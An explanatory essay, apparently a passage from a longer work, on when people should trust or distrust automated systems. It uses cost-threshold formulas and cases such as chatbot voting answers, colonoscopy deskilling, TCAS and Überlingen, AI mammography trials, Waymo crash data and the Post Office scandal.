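Voters can ask a chatbot where to vote or when registration closes, but election offices publish the answers. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) reports a test of seven chatbots done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of their answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in ten for ChatGPT, one in four for Copilot and one in three for Claude. Anthropic said part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, but the nonprofit said the web interface gave comparable results.

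Suppose the official page is always right and takes one minute longer to use than accepting the chatbot's answer. The formula for a fallback that never errs then implies that a voter should rely on a chatbot with a 14% error rate only if a wrong answer would waste less than about seven minutes of her time. A trip to the wrong polling place usually takes longer than that. If it wastes an hour, she should rely on the chatbot only if it is wrong less than 1.7% of the time. If a wrong answer makes her miss the registration deadline, she may lose her vote in that election, and she is unlikely to notice the mistake in time.

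A voter has to open the official page to check the chatbot's answer, so if she is going to open it anyway, she gains nothing by asking the chatbot first. That is a reason to stop using the chatbot for this kind of question, even if it has never given her a wrong answer. The same reasoning doesn't apply to explaining an unfamiliar voting system or to tasks unrelated to elections.

A chatbot can still help her find the page by giving her a link instead of an answer. She is more likely to notice a broken link or a page for the wrong county than a plausible but outdated date. She also has to check that the site is official, since someone who wants to mislead voters can build a convincing imitation. Developers could set the same limit for everyone by having the chatbot refer people with questions about voting procedures to the election office.

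The argument weakens if the official source is hard to find or understand. Someone who needs an hour to work out the rules, and may still misread them, has a higher *D* than someone who needs a minute. When the lookup takes a minute and the source is reliable, the cost ratio is high even for fairly small mistakes.

### Loss of skill through routine reliance

People who rely on AI routinely may become worse at doing the work without it. This loss doesn't fit neatly into *T*, because it can occur even when the system gives the right answer. Let *S* be the cost of the skill lost each time someone relies on the system. Relying then costs *pT* + *S* on average, and it is the better choice only when

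*p* < (*D* − *S*)/(*D* + *T*)

If leaving an invoice to the tool adds 12 seconds to the bookkeeper's typing later, *S* is 0.2 minutes, and her threshold falls from 3.0% to 2.4%. If *S* is larger than *D*, she shouldn't rely on even a perfect tool. But she learns nothing about *S* from a failure, so the loss of skill is a reason to be cautious from the start, not to react sharply after an error.

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

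Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The researchers suggest that regular exposure to AI made doctors less attentive when they had to work without it.

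The study can't establish that AI caused the fall. It was observational, compared different patients in different months, and did not test the doctors' skills directly. Venet Osmani, a researcher in clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre that a heavier workload might be responsible. The total number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards. Tired or hurried doctors could miss more adenomas without having lost any skill.

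The results with AI are another reason for caution. In the second period, doctors who used it found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 examinations, a lower rate than before the centres had AI. In randomised trials, AI has usually improved detection. Perhaps the patients or the workload had changed. Budzyń and colleagues raise another possibility, that the doctors working without AI in those trials had already become worse through exposure to it, which would have made AI look more helpful than it was.

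If the loss is real, the harm it does can also be hard to see. As a doctor's unaided performance gets worse, so does the fallback, and the formula favors relying on AI even when the AI fails more often, as it did for the bookkeeper who misread invoices herself. Each later decision to rely on AI can be correct even if the habit as a whole was a mistake. Less skilled people may also catch fewer errors when they check the output, and they will be less prepared if the system breaks down or, as Marai and colleagues warn, becomes less accurate as conditions change.

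Checking the output only partly addresses this problem, because someone who merely approves an answer gets little practice in finding one. These harms are a reason to limit when people use the system. A doctor could examine a recorded video before seeing the AI's marks, or perform some examinations without AI. Practicing on a recorded video puts no patient at risk. Marai and colleagues likewise consider AI appropriate for checking work or exploring ideas after people have tried to solve a problem themselves.

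Some skills are not worth preserving in this way. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance* contrasts calculators, which are highly reliable and replace a narrow skill, with language models, which can weaken critical reasoning, writing and judgement at once. The gap in reliability may shrink as models improve. But people need judgement to decide whether a model's answer is right, so losing it does more harm than losing speed at long division.

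## In which uses does misplaced distrust cost more, and to whom?

The adaptive argument for distrusting automation holds only if the fallback is safe. If the alternative to the machine is an overworked controller, a doctor outside her speciality or an ordinary driver, refusing to rely on the machine can do more harm than relying on it wrongly. The person who refuses is also often not the one who gets hurt, so whether misplaced distrust is the worse error depends on whose harm is counted.

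### Two alarms

On 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner carrying a party of schoolchildren and a cargo plane were approaching each other at the same height over Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both had TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which detects nearby aircraft and instructs each crew to climb or descend. TCAS instructed the airliner's crew to climb, but the air traffic controller in Zurich, who was working alone and had noticed the danger late, had ordered them to descend, and they followed his order. The cargo crew obeyed TCAS and also descended. The collision killed all 71 people on the two planes.

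TCAS had not failed the airliner's crew before. They received conflicting instructions, and German investigators found that the rules at the time did not make clear which took priority. TCAS coordinates its instructions so that the aircraft move apart, which works only if both crews obey. The cargo crew correctly obeyed, but their decision proved fatal because the airliner's crew descended. Pilots now have to follow TCAS even when a controller contradicts it. A rule this strict is reasonable only for a thoroughly tested system, and Katz (2025) describes how regulators' acceptance of TCAS and its successor, ACAS X, depends on validation.

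On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when a new satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, and ground radar had detected nothing. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for launches.

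| | Collision alarm | Missile alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Acting on a false alarm** | A needless climb or descent | Possibly a nuclear war |
| **Ignoring a true alarm** | Possibly a collision | Less time to respond to an attack |

Acting on a false alarm is misplaced trust, and ignoring a true one is misplaced distrust. If *z* is the harm of the first error divided by the harm of the second, people should act on an alarm if the probability that it is false is below 1/(1 + *z*). Suppose a collision would do 1,000 times as much harm as a needless change of altitude. Then *z* is 1/1,000 and the threshold is 99.9%, so a pilot should obey the alarm even if 99 out of 100 alarms are false. If retaliating against an imaginary attack would do 1,000 times as much harm as failing to respond to a real one, *z* is 1,000 and the threshold is 0.1%.

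Nobody knows the true ratio for a nuclear attack. Ignoring a real one would have been terrible, but retaliation would not have saved the people under the first missiles. Petrov also had a little time, because radar would have picked up real missiles within minutes. A pilot with a collision alarm has well under a minute and often can't see the other plane.

### Alarms and silences

Whether misplaced trust or misplaced distrust is worse can also vary within a single device. Researchers who study warning systems distinguish compliance, which is acting on an alarm, from reliance, which in this narrower sense is doing nothing because there is no alarm. Yamani (2025), in *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust in Highly Automated AAM Environments*, illustrates both with a smoke detector. People comply when they leave the building because it goes off, and they rely on it when they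 stay inside because it is silent.

People should decide separately how much to trust a smoke detector's alarms and its silence, rather than whether to trust it in general. Ignoring a true alarm is far worse than going outside for nothing, so they should trust its alarms readily. But sleeping through a fire it missed is far worse than getting up to check the kitchen, so they should be slower to trust its silence.

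A failure usually affects a smoke detector's two signals, alarm and silence, differently as well. A false alarm gives a user reason to trust the next alarm a little less, but no reason to doubt the detector when it is quiet, because a detector that goes off too easily is less likely to miss a fire. Someone who removes the battery because of burnt toast loses both the alarms and the silence, which was still good evidence that there was no fire.

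People respond less to alarms after many false ones, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. This complicates the smoke detector principle, because the body produces pain and fever automatically, but a person who has to respond to an alarm may stop doing so.

Suppose 10 out of 10,000 flights are in danger of collision. A sensitive alarm detects all 10 but also gives 990 false alarms. A less sensitive one detects 9 and gives 90 false alarms. If crews obey 95% of the less sensitive device's alarms, they avoid 8.55 collisions on average. The sensitive device does better only if crews obey more than 85.5% of its alarms. A designer who considers the harm from each type of error but ignores how often crews will obey the alarm can therefore choose a more sensitive device that prevents fewer collisions.

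Systems that look for underwater mines in sonar images operate at a sensitive setting to reduce the risk of missing one, according to *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021). The resulting false alarms can make operators trust and use the systems less.

An influential 2007 experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley suggested that false alarms do more damage than misses. Thirty-two students tracked a target while an automated aid helped them monitor a second display. An aid prone to false alarms reduced both their compliance with its alarms and their reliance on its silence, while one prone to misses appeared to reduce only their reliance. One possible explanation is that people notice a false alarm at once but may never notice a miss.

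Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors in a simulated drone collision avoidance task*, made the two errors equally noticeable. Their 68 participants monitored drones with a collision avoidance aid. One version of the aid was always right, and the others were right 70% of the time. Participants acted on the aid's alarms more when it was prone to misses, and relied on its silence more when it was prone to false alarms. This is sensible, because if a device's only errors are misses, all its alarms are real.

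Ratings of trust, by contrast, fell by about the same amount whichever type of error the aid made, and they rose during the experiment only among people whose aid was perfect. If the researchers had measured only trust, they would have missed the difference in behaviour.

It is harder to say whether participants in the drone experiment distrusted the aid too much. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research suggesting that an aid less than about 70 to 75% reliable can leave people worse off than no aid at all, so some of the distrust may have been justified. Yamani calls error rates of about 30% unrealistically high, so pilots may treat a much more reliable system differently.

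False alarms don't always make people stop responding to alarms. In *A Process Model of Trust in Automation* (2014), Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton had 60 students operate a simulated drill that earned three minerals a second. A tone signalled that a cart in a hidden window might be full, and responding to a full cart earned another 100 minerals. The students checked the window after about 97% of the tones, and this share did not differ significantly between systems with false alarm rates from 3% to 15%. If a check took two seconds, the student lost six minerals, so checking was worthwhile whenever the chance of a full cart was above 6%, and more than half of the tones were correct. Zuniga and colleagues think the false alarms didn't put the students off because they lost almost nothing by checking.

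When people can't check an automated aid's advice, judging each recommendation separately may not help. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants followed an aid's correct advice 74.6% of the time and its wrong advice 68% of the time. A pilot who was this poor at telling false alarms from real ones would be safer obeying every alarm.

### Diagnosis

In medicine, the human alternative can be much less accurate than the machine. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports a test in which the company's system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. Park Jeong-min's report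 for the Korean outlet iNews24 (2026) adds that there were 304 hard cases and that physicians without reference materials solved only 22% of them.

As in the bookkeeper's case, if errors are independent and equally harmful, *z* can be at most (1 − *h*)/*h*, where *h* is the fallback's error rate. The table shows this limit for physicians who err on 64% of the hard cases and 53% of the emergency ones. The last row is for hypothetical specialists who solve 75% of the hard cases.

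| Fallback | Highest possible *z* | How much worse the AI's errors must be to justify preferring the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| **Generalists, hard cases** | 0.56 | 3.8 times |
| **Generalists, emergency cases** | 0.89 | 2.7 times |
| **Imagined specialists, hard cases** | 3.0 | 1.5 times |

For the generalists, *z* is below 1, so misplaced distrust is the worse error on average. The imagined specialists are also less accurate than the AI, so preferring them would still need a reason, but a much weaker one than preferring the generalists would. The comparison with specialists matters because, as Park reports, the news site TechCrunch objected that specialists or teams of doctors handle such difficult cases in real hospitals.

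EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish how patients would fare. In a real hospital, someone has to decide what to ask a confused patient, notice that she looks worse than she did an hour ago, and treat her before the diagnosis is certain. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, made a similar point about a separate study in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. The AI in that study gave second opinions, which is different from making decisions in real time or managing patients. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study of real patients.

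A second opinion may be the best use for such a system anyway, because a doctor can consider its suggestion without accepting it. Refusing even to look at the suggestion is much harder to defend than refusing to follow it. If the AI and the doctors erred independently on the hard cases, at least one of them would be right 89% of the time. If the doctors solved no case that the AI missed, the figure would be 83%. Both are far above the 36% that the doctors managed alone. The doctor would still have to find out which diagnosis was right, but a further test can often settle that.

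### Breast screening

The evidence from breast screening is stronger because it includes a large randomised trial. The Swedish MASAI trial assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI estimated each woman's risk, so one radiologist could read most of the low-risk mammograms and two could read the riskiest.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's paper, reports that radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading to do. The latest results, from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after screening did not find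 them.

| | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| **Interval cancers per 1,000 women** | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| **Share of cancers found at screening** | 81% | 74% |
| **Healthy women correctly cleared** | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 12% drop in interval cancers could be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that AI was not appreciably worse on this measure, and it did. The Royal Australian College of General Practitioners also reports 27% fewer interval cancers of aggressive types in the AI group.

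These results suggest that a programme screening 100,000 women a year would find about 140 fewer cancers at screening in each year it rejected AI. Some of those cancers might never have caused harm, and doctors would find others later, so this isn't a count of lives lost. But the expert panel thinks the benefit is real, since most of the extra cancers found with AI were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

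A hospital that was cautious earlier was not necessarily wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, the trial's first analysis, of 80,033 women, found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The new results on interval cancers then removed another reason for caution, the fear that AI might find more harmless cancers while missing dangerous ones.

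The trial also tested AI together with radiologists, so a patient can accept every result above and still distrust a machine reading her mammogram alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* notes that randomised-trial evidence of increased detection comes from one country and one AI system, and recommends that each programme test its system locally.

In a British study, Google's mammography system found 54.1% of cancers in past NHS mammograms, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist to read them. The study's paper, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, also reports that when the researchers ran the system at 12 working sites without letting it affect care, the data differed from the earlier data and the system's threshold needed adjusting. A programme that had trusted the earlier results might have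 recalled too many women or too few. A silent trial like this quickly shows whether caution is still necessary, without affecting patients' care.

England is testing AI-aided breast cancer screening in a £10 million programme that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). This is a reasonable compromise between adopting AI everywhere and waiting, because some of the women will benefit from AI while the rest provide the comparison.

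### Driverless cars and the cost of waiting

People who refuse to ride in a driverless car usually end up in a car with a human driver. In a peer-reviewed paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared human drivers with Waymo's cars, which had driven 56.7 million miles without a human driver on board. The cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had on similar roads, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

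On these figures, preferring the human driver makes sense only if a serious crash by a driverless car is more than six times as bad as one by a human. A passenger who feels betrayed when a machine hurts her might think the driverless crash is somewhat worse, but probably not six times as bad.

The comparison has limits. Most of the researchers worked for Waymo. Their estimate for human drivers has to allow for minor crashes that nobody reports to the police, and it includes drunk and distracted drivers in the average. If a sober, attentive driver has half the average rate of serious crashes, the reduction falls from 85% to 70%. The 85% is also uncertain because serious crashes were rare. About 1.3 people die on American roads per 100 million miles driven, so we would expect fewer than one death over this distance, which is too few for a useful comparison.

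The record also covers only one company's cars, and that company chose where and when they would drive. It doesn't justify trusting a competitor's cars, or a driver-assistance system that needs a person to take over.

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves of the RAND Corporation asked how safe driverless cars should be before the public can use them. They simulated American road deaths under many assumptions about how quickly the cars would spread and improve. One policy allowed the cars once they were 10% safer than human drivers, while the others waited until the cars were 75% or 90% safer. In nearly all the scenarios, the early policy saved more lives, sometimes hundreds of thousands over several decades.

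In a hypothetical city with 1,000 serious crashes a year, driverless cars could do a fifth of the driving. Cars that are 10% safer than human drivers would prevent 20 crashes a year, and cars that are 75% safer would prevent 150. If the 75% safer cars arrive in five years whatever the city does, waiting for them means 100 crashes that the 10% safer cars would have prevented.

The conclusion depends on how people react to failures. Suppose that a horrifying crash by one of the early cars turns the public against driverless cars, and the better ones arrive a year late. The city then prevents 20 crashes that year instead of 150, and the 130 additional crashes wipe out the benefit of starting early. The break-even delay is about nine months. Public distrust can therefore make an early start backfire, even when the cars are safer than human drivers from the first day.

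Something similar happened to Cruise, a driverless car company owned mostly by General Motors. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and dragged her along the road. California suspended the company's permits, partly because officials said it had withheld information about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. One crash was weak evidence about how often Cruise's cars failed. The company's lack of openness was a stronger reason for the suspension, because it was evidence that outsiders could not rely on what Cruise said about the cars' safety.

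### Who bears the costs of each error

A patient who sets her own insulin dose, like those in Lin's study, suffers from both misplaced trust and misplaced distrust. A doctor, firm or regulator may face blame only for misplaced trust. If a regulator approves a harmful device, the victims and their lawyers can usually say who approved it. Patients who die because a good device arrived two years late seldom know that it would have saved them.

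Let *A* be the blame that a decision-maker faces for misplaced trust, and *B* the blame for misplaced distrust, in the same units as *T* and *D*. If she also cares fully about the harm to others, her stopping threshold is

(*D* + *B*)/(*D* + *B* + *T* + *A*)

Suppose a doctor and a diagnostic system recommend different treatments, exactly one of which is right. The wrong one does the patient 10 units of harm, whoever recommended it. For the patient, and for society if blame only shifts harm from one person to another, *z* is 1 and the threshold is 50%. But if the doctor follows the system and it is wrong, she faces a complaint that is as bad for her as another 20 units of harm, whereas nobody complains if she overrules it and it was right.

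| | *T* + *A* | *D* + *B* | *z* | Stopping threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Patient** | 10 | 10 | 1 | 50% |
| **Doctor, blamed for misplaced trust** | 30 | 10 | 3 | 25% |
| **Doctor, blamed for both errors** | 30 | 30 | 1 | 50% |

Suppose the machine is wrong in 30% of these disagreements. The doctor overrules it every time, because 30% is above her threshold. Of 100 such patients, 70 get the wrong treatment, compared with 30 if she had followed the machine. Her caution is rational for her, but it means that 40 more patients get the wrong treatment.

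The hospital could correct this by removing the blame for following the machine or by adding equal blame for wrongly overruling it. The second option makes each error worse for the doctor, so it also gives her more reason to order a test before choosing. But it is hard to apply if nobody finds out what would have happened under the treatment she rejected.

Real blame may be less one-sided. In 2021, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who harmed a patient after accepting or rejecting an AI system's advice. When the AI recommended standard treatment, people held the doctor less liable if she accepted the advice. When it recommended an unusual treatment, rejecting it and giving the standard one did not similarly reduce her liability. This suggests juries would not generally punish doctors for using AI. But a doctor's behaviour depends on the blame she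 expects, and she may expect more than a jury would assign. Colleagues can also judge her differently from a jury, as in Weitzner's model of workers who overrule a good algorithm to protect their reputations.

The mismatch can also make an organisation trust a machine too much. Suppose a benefits office saves $50 per claim by letting software decide instead of a person who never makes mistakes. A wrongful refusal does the claimant $3,000 of harm, but it costs the office money only if she appeals. One in ten wrongly refused claimants appeal, at $200 each, so the office loses an average of $20 per error and would save money even if the software wrongly refused everyone. If the claimant's harm counts as well, the office should use the software only if it wrongly refuses fewer than 1.7% of claims. An office that looks only at its own budget has no reason to notice when the error rate rises above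 this.

### Distrust among the people affected

The claimant in this example never chose to rely on the software. She can appeal, complain, withhold information or avoid the office, but she can't switch to another system. Knowles, Richards and colleagues (2022) argue in *Humble Machines* that people in her position distrust AI because it distrusts them. They mean that its owners set it to avoid trusting the wrong person, and that this harms people who deserved trust.

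Suppose a lender loses $10,000 if a borrower defaults and earns $1,000 if she repays. The cost ratio is 10, so the lender should refuse anyone with more than a 9.1% chance of defaulting. If every applicant in a group has a 15% chance of defaulting, the lender refuses them all, although 85 out of 100 would have repaid.

Knowles and colleagues propose "humble trust", in which designers give due weight to the harm of wrongly distrusting someone. If a wrongful refusal does $2,000 of harm to the applicant, counting that harm raises *D* from $1,000 to $3,000 and the threshold to 23%. The lender would then accept the whole group. For every 100 loans, borrowers who repay would be $170,000 better off and the lender would lose $65,000. Society would gain, leaving aside any harm a default does to the borrower, but a private lender won't choose to lose $650 a loan. Someone else, such as a government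 or the lender's other customers, would therefore have to pay for humble trust.

A very cautious threshold can also make decisions worse. Knowles and colleagues explain that a system that has to find slight signs of untrustworthiness may use weak correlations that have nothing to do with a person's character. In Indiana's automated welfare system, a missing signature could count as "failure to cooperate", and thousands of people lost benefits they were entitled to. Officials who expect widespread fraud may also take a high refusal rate as evidence that the system works. The refusals keep them from seeing evidence of their mistakes, just as the employer never learns how rejected applicants would have performed.

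The theory is a plausible explanation of distrust among people who have lost benefits or been refused loans. It is less clear that it explains distrust among the general public, most of whom have probably never had such an experience. Knowles and colleagues offer an argument and a set of cases, but they did not measure whether people who were wrongly refused distrust AI more than others do. Some of those people may distrust the government or the bank instead.

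Paaßen and colleagues are less concerned with restoring trust. They give the example of an insurer that uses a system to score customers' health risks. Even if independent agencies certified the system on every technical measure, a customer would still have good reason to distrust it, because the insurer makes more money if the system overestimates her risk. Neither a lower error rate nor a persuasive explanation of her score would remove this conflict of interest.

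The two papers agree that public distrust can be reasonable, but they recommend different remedies. Humble trust is a way of designing the system, so it depends on the owner's willingness to count other people's losses. Healthy distrust protects people when the owner isn't willing, so it is the better guide for dealing with the insurer, whose interests conflict with its customers' by design. If an agency wants to pay everyone who qualifies, changing the threshold may do more good than encouraging claimants to be suspicious.

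Distrust can hurt the people it is supposed to protect. Someone who avoids a benefits office because she expects its software to flag her for fraud loses the money, just as she would if the software had rejected her claim. Paaßen and colleagues allow for this to some extent, since they think trust and distrust can coexist. A patient might trust a risk score when her doctor uses it to choose a test and distrust the same score when her insurer uses it to set her premium. The score is equally accurate in both cases, but the doctor, unlike the insurer, has no reason to want it to be high.

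In the British Post Office scandal, managers made both errors at once by trusting faulty software over their staff. From 2000, the Post Office's new accounting software showed shortfalls at some branches. The money was not missing, but managers assumed that the people running the branches had stolen it. More than 700 of them faced prosecution. Branch staff suffered nearly all of the harm from the managers' mistake.

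Many branch managers paid the supposed shortfalls themselves because they could not prove their innocence against the software's figures. An appeal is how an affected person checks an output, and it is worthwhile only if they can afford it and someone will listen. If the Post Office had paid for an independent examination of the accounts whenever a branch manager disputed them, examiners would have kept finding the same few faults in different branches.
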